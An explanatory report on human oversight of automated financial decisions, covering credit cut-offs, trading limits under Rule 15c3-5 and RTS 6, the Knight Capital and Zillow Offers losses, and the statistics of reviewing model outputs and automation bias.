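# Human involvement in automated financial decisions: what oversight means and what it costs

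## How financial decisions are automated and where people take part

An automated decision is one that software makes, and often carries out, without a person deciding that particular case. Banks automate decisions to grant or refuse credit cards and to block card payments that look fraudulent. Trading firms automate decisions to buy and sell securities, and companies of all kinds automate payments to suppliers. The practice is about as old as commercial computing. In *Intelligent financial system*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) note that the IBM 650, a 1954 computer, became popular partly because it made financial work more efficient.

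People still take part, mainly by setting the limits within which the software works, checking its output, and approving some transactions before they take effect. The usual term for all of this is "human oversight." It covers both a credit officer who spends an hour on one file and a committee that looks at default rates every quarter, though they see different facts and can prevent different mistakes.

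### One loan and one invoice

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £20,000 to buy an oven, and a manufacturer receives a £4,800 invoice from its packaging supplier. Automated systems for handling such cases differ in detail, but most go through the same stages: data come in, a model produces an output, a rule turns that output into a decision, the system acts, and it keeps a record.

For the bakery, the data are the application form, a credit file and perhaps a year of bank transactions. Lenders increasingly add alternative data, such as payment behaviour and cash flow, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. A model uses the data to estimate the chance that the bakery will fail to repay, say 3%. The bank then applies a rule to that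 estimate. It might approve anyone below 4%, decline anyone above 8% and pass everyone in between to a loan officer. At 3% the bakery gets an offer, and the bank pays out the loan once the owner signs. The bank records the inputs, the version of the model, the score, the rule and the time. Without this record, nobody could later explain a refusal or check whether the model had become less accurate.

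The invoice goes through similar steps. Software reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number, then checks them against the purchase order and the delivery note. A model rates how unusual the invoice looks compared with the supplier's earlier ones. Under the rule, the software pays automatically if the documents agree, the rating is low, the account number is unchanged and the amount is under £5,000. This invoice meets those conditions, so the software pays it in Friday's batch and records the payment in the ledger.

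Now suppose the account number had changed. The supplier may have switched banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice, and the documents alone aren't enough to tell which. The rule therefore sends the case to a clerk, who phones the supplier on a number already on file. Passing a case from software to a person because it meets a preset condition is called escalation.

A person can step into either process at several points.

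| What the person does | The loan | The supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a parameter | A credit committee fixes the 4% and 8% cut-offs | The finance director fixes the £5,000 limit |
| Checks an output | An analyst compares the score with the bakery's accounts | A clerk compares the amount the software read with the invoice itself |
| Approves an action | A loan officer signs off the offer before it goes out | A manager releases Friday's batch |
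| Overrules the software | An officer lends despite a score of 9%, because a fire explains the one bad year | A clerk holds back a payment that passed every test, because the goods arrived damaged |
| Stops the system | The head of risk suspends automatic approvals after defaults jump | The treasurer halts all payments after a fraud |

A person may have one of these powers without the others. A clerk may be able to check an amount but have no authority to hold the payment. A manager may have that authority but release the batch without reading it, which is known as rubber-stamping. The powers also differ in how many cases they affect. An override, which is a person's decision that replaces the software's recommendation, changes one case. A decision parameter is a number or rule fixed in advance, and it governs every later case, very few of which the people who set it will see. Stopping the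 system also affects every case, including those the software was getting right.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's position by reference to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in data, decides and acts.

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. This person sees one case at a time and may know things that the data leave out, like the fire at the bakery. But an officer who handles forty applications a week cannot notice wider patterns, such as the model scoring bakeries too harshly across the whole country. The officer also sees the software's recommendation, often before forming a view, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

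With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The person sees volumes, alerts and changes such as a sudden rise in refusals, but doesn't read most individual cases, and faults that trigger no alert go unnoticed. If the system makes thousands of decisions a minute, the person can rarely prevent the first errors but can step in to prevent more.

A human over the loop sets aims and limits and reviews results in aggregate. The harsh treatment of bakeries is visible only from this position, as a gap between groups in the figures. The evidence arrives late, however, and is incomplete. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, so default statistics don't capture sound borrowers refused in error.

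One system can place people in more than one of these positions, so the label "human in the loop" means little unless it is clear which decision the human approves. The Financial Stability Board's report describes a large international bank that built an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal) to look for new fraud patterns among the more than 80 million signals the bank already monitored each day. The agent proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. The report calls this human-in-the-loop oversight, which is accurate for the rules, but the rules can then stop card payments without an analyst seeing them. The arrangement may well be sensible. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026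 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though this comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the agent.

The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records some participants' view that AI agents challenge the very concept of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes, which in effect moves people from in the loop to on or over it. Firms that pay for manual checks have an interest in making this argument, but the Financial Stability Board lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions about AI.

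*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides an earlier, finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and acts without regard to the person. The middle levels are the useful ones for finance. At level 4 the computer suggests one option; at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves; at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead; at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. A payment batch that leaves at five o'clock unless somebody objects is at level 6, somewhere between "in the loop" and "on the loop". This is a much weaker safeguard than a required signature because silence counts as consent.

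The paper also proposed applying the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. The bakery's bank could automate the first two almost entirely and still leave the choice to an officer. The officer would have full authority over the decision but almost no control over the facts behind it. If the software misread the bakery's turnover, the officer would have little chance of catching the error at final approval.

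### Rules, scores, drafts and agents

What a reviewer has to look at depends on the kind of software, and four kinds matter here.

Fixed rules are the oldest way to automate financial decisions. A person writes a rule, such as "if the amount exceeds £5,000, ask a manager", and the computer applies it. A reviewer can read the rule and say exactly why a payment stopped. Aldasoro and colleagues describe early rule-based systems as generally easy to interpret but rigid and in need of much human supervision. They also link rule-based trading programs to cascade effects in the US stock market crash of 1987, which suggests that readable rules can still do harm in combination.

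Scoring models calculate from past cases how much each piece of information should count. The weight given to a late phone bill, for example, comes from the records of thousands of earlier borrowers rather than from a rule written by staff. The techniques include neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Several banks let such models approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, according to the Financial Stability Board. Other banks send the model's output to staff. One regional bank in the Board's report uses a model to flag small businesses whose cash flow is deteriorating. In 2022 the model flagged over 95% of the loans that later went bad, at least three months before they did. The bank says that more than 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default after early talks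 about matters such as new repayment terms. These figures don't show how many healthy firms the model flagged by mistake, and some of the borrowers who avoided default may have done so without the talks.

Lenders use language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues, to draft analysis. A medium-sized commercial bank in the same report built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from a small firm's financial documents and writes a preliminary credit proposal. The tool cut the time for that step from more than a day to 15 minutes. Credit approvers rated over 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, and the tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. The approver still makes the decision, but instead of assembling the figures, they now have to find the errors in a fluent document in which up to a fifth of the extracted data may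 be wrong.

Agents can take actions as well as provide information. Aldasoro and colleagues, writing when such systems were mostly prototypes, described them as advanced language models with planning abilities, long-term memory and access to outside tools. Given the packaging invoice, an agent might notice that the amount does not match the order, email the supplier, amend the order after the reply and schedule the payment. By the time a manager sees the payment for approval, the documents match because the agent changed the order, so the manager also needs the record of the earlier steps. Regulators also treat the move from informing to acting as the important threshold. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the main concern of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, is agents that start to initiate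 transactions, move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale.

Most working systems combine these kinds. The bakery's loan used a scoring model and a fixed rule, and a language model could have written the file note.

### How far adoption has gone

The widest recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covered 628 organisations, including 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional financial institutions. Across these two industry groups, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were actively adopting agents, made up of 29% running pilots and 23% at the more mature stages that the survey calls scaling and transforming. Agent adoption was higher among technology firms (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Among older uses of AI, 57% had at least piloted it for fraud detection and 54% for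 credit risk modelling, compared with 79% for automating internal processes.

British figures say more about what the agents may do. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, with its detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. The breakdown by autonomy, in which one firm can appear more than once, runs as follows:

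| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act on their own, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 46% deserves at least as much attention as the 2% that press coverage has tended to lead with, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may not need anyone to approve individual cases; people contribute by setting the rules. Those agents seem to handle mostly low-stakes work. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

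JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. The ban presumably concerns newer systems built on language models, since software has traded at high speed for decades. *Governing AI across the financial services sector*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that 11% of British firms already used AI for algorithmic trading, a figure apparently from the regulators' 2024 survey. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board saw little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy. Low figures for agents do not mean that people decide most trades or most card applications, because older software has made many of those decisions for years.

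None of these surveys measures the whole industry. Overall AI use among the British respondents rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Large firms also strongly influence the results. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that the ten biggest users accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. A government survey from early 2025, cited in the British *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI. Such a survey counts a small broker and a global bank equally, and most firms are small.

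Banks expect to automate many more decisions. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). FT Longitude conducted the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell software for this purpose, so the figure may be too high. But 55% of the firms in the Cambridge survey named loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI.

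## Setting the rules and limits, and stopping a system that goes wrong

The credit committee at the bakery's bank set two cut-offs months earlier, and these determined the outcome of the bakery's application and thousands of others. The committee never reads the bakery's application. A short calculation shows how a bank should set such a cut-off.

### The credit cut-off

Suppose a lender earns a profit *g* on each loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on each loan that ends in default. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit on a loan is

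(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

The lender gains on average when this amount is above zero, which means when *g* is greater than *p*(*g* + *L*). It should therefore lend when

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = $1,000 and *L* = $5,000, the cut-off is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. On average, a borrower with a 10% chance of default brings in $400, and one with a 20% chance costs the lender $200.

Only the ratio of *L* to *g* matters, and the formula can also be used to work out the ratio a cutoff implies. A bank that declines everyone with a default risk above 8%, as the bakery's bank does, is treating the loss from a default as 11.5 times the profit from a repaid loan, whether or not anyone on its committee has stated that ratio.

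The loan contract largely determines *g*. *L* is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the borrower still owes at default and how much the lender can recover. Suppose a lender has 30,000 applicants whose default probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 30%. If it believes *L* is $5,000, it sets the cut-off at 16.7% and makes about 16,700 loans. The table shows its expected profit for other true values of *L*, next to the expected profit with the right cut-off.

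| True loss per default | Right cut-off | Profit with the right cut-off | Profit with the 16.7% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 28.6% | $14.3m | $11.8m |
| $5,000 | 16.7% | $8.3m | $8.3m |
| $10,000 | 9.1% | $4.5m | $1.4m |
| $12,000 | 7.7% | $3.8m | −$1.4m |

If a default really costs $10,000, rather than the $5,000 that the committee assumed, the lender has approved about 7,600 people it should have refused, and together they cost it $3.2 million. Nobody would notice the mistake from the default rate, because the model is accurate and about 8.3% of the loans go bad, as it predicted. An officer who checked individual files would also find accurate scores in all of them. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the average loss per default with the committee's assumption.

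The opposite mistake, overestimating the cost of a default, is even easier to miss. If a default costs only $2,500, the lender turns away about 11,900 people who would have been profitable on average. But it earns $11.8 million instead of the $8.3 million it expected, and few managers investigate higher profits than they expected.

The formula simplifies by giving every borrower the same *g* and *L* and leaving out the cost of the lender's own capital. It also treats *p* and *L* as fixed, although both rise in a recession, when more borrowers default and the assets they pledged sell for less. The cut-off, however, stays where the committee set it.

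### Limits on trading

Unlike a credit cut-off, which sorts good decisions from bad ones, trading limits only contain the damage when a program goes wrong. Suppose a program should buy 1,000 shares at $20. A maximum order size blocks the order if the program mistakenly asks for a million shares, and a price band blocks it if the program offers $200 a share. Neither helps if the program sends the correct order 10,000 times, because each order is within both limits. A firm needs a capital threshold for that, which rejects any order that would take the firm's total exposure above a set amount. The last resort is a kill switch, which cancels all the orders still waiting in the market.

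In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, made limits of this kind compulsory in November 2010. Its Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains that it also covers brokers that give customers such access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) puts the financial limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen their own limits. The EU's counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, is more detailed.

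| | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Reject orders outside price or size limits, and apparent duplicates | Block orders outside price bands or above a maximum value or volume |
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold for the customer or the firm | Block orders that put the firm's own risk thresholds in danger |
| Repeated orders | Apply price and size limits over short periods as well as order by order | Cap the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
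| Emergency stop | No explicit kill switch | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk function monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Sign-off | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | A person whom senior management designates authorises each launch or substantial update |

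Neither law sets specific thresholds. According to Mondaq's summary, the answers to common questions that SEC staff published in 2014 left the choice to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, lists recurring failures in how firms make that choice. Some firms set thresholds that make no sense for their business or cannot document why they chose them. Others let an exchange choose the thresholds.

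RTS 6 is more specific about when a person must act. After the software disables a strategy for repeating itself too often, the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and the exception covers only that trade. The risk function must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it.

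The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says a kill switch must let a firm withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. ESMA accepts anything from written procedures to one button at the top of the system. A kill switch cancels orders but cannot reverse trades, so the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought. Stopping can also do harm, for example when a program has bought shares and has not yet made the sale that would offset the risk. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. The Financial Stability Board describes a gentler version in which a system moves gradually from autonomous to human operation.

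### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of one morning's trading. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to it for a year by then. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

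Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail investors. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The code also reused a yes-or-no setting on each order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and didn't test Power Peg again. When the firm installed the new code, starting on 27 July, a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

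On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag activated Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short, meaning it owed shares it did not own.

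From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the router with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, so staff had to know the limits already. It produced no automatic alerts and ran late when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

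The technology team therefore searched for the fault while the router kept trading. Knight had given its staff no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those as well.

If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by almost $150 million a minute and would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even an alert within five seconds, the standard RTS 6 later set, would have arrived after some $12 million of unwanted trades. Only an automatic block could have kept the loss trivial. Someone with clear authority to disconnect the router could still have prevented most of the trades by doing so after five minutes. Knight had people watching, but it had no automatic block and nobody with that authority.

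Knight's compliance department had also concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, after an assessment that largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The assessment did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice the wording. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

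### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, lost a similar amount more slowly. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. The business relied on an algorithm to help set its offers.

On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

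Michigan Public (2021) reported from the company's disclosures that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The Associated Press' *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'* reported that when Zillow paused its purchases about two weeks earlier, it had given a different reason, a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labour and supplies.

Investors who sued Zillow offer another explanation. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order that allows them to sue as a group, sets out their allegations without deciding whether they are true. The investors say Zillow at first based its offers on the algorithm and the views of specialist pricing analysts. Then, to catch up with competitors, it started "Project Ketchup", under which purchasing managers added systematic "overlays"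 of up to 7% to the algorithm's price. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. An appeals court left the investor group intact in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). The allegations have yet to be tested at trial, which is set for September 2027, according to Law360's case page, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2021).

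People often cite Zillow as a company that trusted an algorithm too much. According to investors, though, managers used a single parameter to overrule the algorithm thousands of times, and analysts' judgement about particular houses counted for less than before. These explanations could both be true, since an uncertain forecast becomes more dangerous when somebody adds 7% to it, which is $28,000 on a $400,000 house.

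Whichever explanation is right, mistakes in offers of this kind don't cancel out. Owners tend to accept an offer that is $20,000 too high and sell to someone else if it is $20,000 too low, so a buyer whose estimates are right on average still ends up mostly with houses it overvalued. The buyer also discovers its mistakes late, because it learns what a house is worth only when it sells it. Zillow was buying more than three houses for every one it sold, so it had committed the money before it could discover most of its mistakes.

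### Software that proposes the rules

Until recently, people wrote the rules and software applied them. The fraud agent described earlier now drafts rules for its bank, though the bank's analysts still approve each one. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank's own engineers and data scientists built the agent in three months. It runs continuously, rating how serious a suspicious pattern is and analysing the context before it drafts a rule.

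Approving a rule is a different task from approving a payment. Suppose the agent proposes to block any card payment above £300 to a merchant that opened in the past month. Before deciding, an analyst can test the rule on last month's payments, and might find that it would have stopped 200 frauds and 1,800 honest purchases. The rule would then be worth having only if an average fraud costs the bank and its customers more than nine times as much as blocking an honest purchase. Setting the credit cut-off involves the same kind of trade-off, and the analyst needs an estimate of both costs to make it.

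This arrangement makes good use of the analysts' limited time. The bank processes millions of payments a day, far more than its analysts could read, while an afternoon spent testing a rule affects every later payment it covers. But approval protects customers only if the analysts sometimes refuse. The Board's case study doesn't include figures for rejected proposals or for honest payments blocked, the two numbers that would best show whether the review is real. Elsewhere in the report, the Board advises firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

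### Whether limits are enough

Some in the industry would like limits to replace most individual approvals. In October 2026 PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* found broad agreement among executives at four payments companies on an approach in which people set the limits, software acts within them, and transactions outside them return to employees. The four companies sell payment services or software, so they benefit if customers delegate more. Their argument still has merit, because only an automatic limit could have acted in time at the speed Knight was trading, and a limit costs almost nothing per decision once set. A shopper who gives a buying agent a mandate with a spending cap relies on the same idea.

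A cut-off based on the wrong *L* pushes every decision in the same direction, whereas forty loan officers who each misjudge the cost of a default will make different errors, some of which offset one another. Zillow's overlays, if the investors describe them correctly, also pushed every offer they were applied to in the same direction. A parameter therefore deserves far more scrutiny than any single decision it governs, yet a committee may spend less time on it than a loan officer spends on one difficult file.

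A limit that was right when it was set can also become wrong as conditions change. The Financial Stability Board lists the belief that the environment will remain predictable as a common misconception, and warns that models trained on historical data may do badly in new market conditions. RTS 6 requires trading firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change. People also alter limits and forget to change them back. FINRA found brokers that raised a customer's threshold during the day without approval or a recorded reason, and brokers with no adequate procedure for restoring the old value. It recommends automatic controls that return a temporary limit to its original level.

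A limit catches only the problems its author had in mind, and this is the hardest weakness to remove. Knight had a price control that stopped orders more than 9.5% away from the best available price. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that type. Most of the firm's other checks came before the router, on the assumption that an order that was correct when it entered the router would be correct when it left. The SEC noted in its order that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

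Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Firms commonly respond to an accident by adding a limit that would have prevented it, but that limit may not prevent a different accident.

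Smaller businesses have the same weakness. The manufacturer's software pays invoices below £5,000 if the documents agree. A dishonest supplier who learns of the limit can send six invoices for £4,800, each with a matching order and delivery note from an accomplice in the warehouse, and collect £28,800 without a manager looking at any of them. A second limit, on the total paid to one supplier in a month, would stop this particular fraud. FINRA has also found brokers that rely on several separate controls and never add up a customer's activity across all of them.

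Tight limits give staff more to review, and staff then start approving items out of habit. If a £500 limit sends most invoices to a manager, the manager will start releasing them unread. For trading, FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until a member of staff decides. It suggests that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This keeps the soft block from becoming a formality, but it takes a second person's time.

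A firm can strengthen its limits by connecting them to the system that sends the orders, testing them against hypothetical accidents as well as past ones, and deciding in advance which loss or volume will trigger a shutdown and who may order one. But a wrong decision can still fall within every limit. A loan to a bakery whose turnover the software misread will pass, as will an invoice for £4,800 that should have been for £3,800, unless someone checks the output.

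## Checking what the model produces

An analyst can find a misread turnover figure by checking one bakery's accounts, but has to compare many files to see that a model scores all bakeries too harshly. Banks therefore check in two ways. In output checking, a person compares one output with the facts of its case. In validation, a team compares many outputs with what happened afterwards, before the bank adopts the model and throughout its use.

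### Validating a model and checking an output

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default. If about 30 of them default, its estimates were accurate, but if 60 do, something is wrong with the model. One borrower's outcome can't show whether the model is accurate, because some borrowers whose risk really is 3% will default.

According to the Financial Stability Board, validators compare a model's predictions with outcomes, run it on data it did not learn from, feed it extreme inputs and compare it with a rival model, ideally one that uses different data or methods. Where possible, they decide beforehand which results would be acceptable, which makes it harder to excuse a poor result later. One large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in testing that it did not consistently beat the existing model. The training data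 also differed from the data the model would process in practice. Somebody checking the new model's outputs one at a time would have struggled to notice either problem. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the old one.

The two activities need different evidence, as three common outputs show.

| | Checking one output | Validating the model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit memo | Compare each figure with the borrower's accounts and recalculate the ratios | Have experts mark a random sample of memos and count the errors |
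| House valuation | Compare it with recent sales nearby and an inspection of the house | Compare several hundred valuations with later sale prices |
| Fraud alert | Compare the payment with the customer's history, and phone the customer if in doubt | Count the alerts that were false and the frauds that raised no alert |

Validating written work takes a large sample. Lijo (2026) sets out the statistics in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how much time AI saves. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of memos contain an error, a bank has to check about 300 and find no errors.

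### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. If this rate is 60%, the reviewer corrects 120 errors and misses 80. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If this rate is 1%, the reviewer introduces errors into 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs. After the review there are 178 errors, 22 fewer than before.

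Write *e* for the software's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false override rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil, which means *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*), or

*f* < *ce* / (1 − *e*)

Here the break-even false override rate is 0.6 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. It falls as the software improves. In the table, the reviewer stays the same and only the software changes.

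| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | about 100 | about 120 | 0.3% |

A reviewer who reduces errors when the software is wrong 2% of the time can add errors once it is wrong only 1% of the time, even if the reviewer is just as careful. A firm that upgrades its model but keeps its old review process can therefore end up with more errors than if it had stopped reviewing.

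This calculation treats all errors as equally costly, but they rarely are. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed past orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model had rated these orders as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent, and 15% were frauds. With only the transaction details, the analysts caught 49% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 19% of the honest orders. When they also saw the model's score, they still caught 49% but wrongly flagged only 12%, and their average review time fell from 79 to 51 seconds. They were right in 77% of cases without the score and 82% with it. Approving every order would have been right in 85%.

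The retailer should still keep its analysts. The researchers put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the order's value and the cost of blocking an honest order at 0.8 times its value. If all orders are the same size, the analysts with the score save about $2.70 in fraud for every dollar they lose on honest customers. In general, if a missed error costs *k* times as much as a wrong override, the break-even false override rate is *k* times what it would be if the two cost the same.

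### What reviewers miss

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, in a summary of earlier research, that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from software and to overlook problems the software did not flag.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested people on a task much like checking a credit memo. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI from each table was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models make. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. They also rejected correct figures. In one table, 79% of participants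 rejected a correct figure that could be recognised as correct only by someone who knew two ways to count emissions from electricity. A bank that tests its reviewers only with typing mistakes will therefore overestimate how well they catch errors that require more knowledge.

Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors than the other participants but rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, but it was only 75 pence. Among the 1,230 people who had answered an earlier questionnaire, those sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

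Experts also give way to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. The rate must be higher among the cases where the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the experts' errors larger. The sample was too small for firm conclusions.

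These results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did work that matched their own jobs. Other studies of that type did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, have little reason to examine advice closely.

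The share of wrong outputs in an experiment can also affect its results. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier study with the same three fraud analysts, used a sample in which half the orders were frauds. Seeing the model's score lowered the analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51%, the opposite of what Amarasinghe and colleagues found at the real fraud rate. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. A bank's reviewers might see one wrong output in fifty, and neither experiment can show how alert people stay when errors are that rare.

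### Why checking gets worse over time

A clerk who checks 25 outputs a day will see an error every two days on average if the error rate is 2%, and about one a month if it is 0.2%. After a long run of correct outputs, people come to think checking is pointless, and in finance they get little feedback to correct that impression. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people could adjust their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds, provided they learned the right answer after each one. A loan officer who accepts a faulty memo may not learn of the error until the loan defaults a year later, and many faulty memos never lead to a default.

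Reviewers who expect too few errors work faster but miss more of them, as Lijo showed in an experiment with AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewers checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told them that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. They also spent less time on each brief, so a manager who tracked only time would have thought the reviews had improved.

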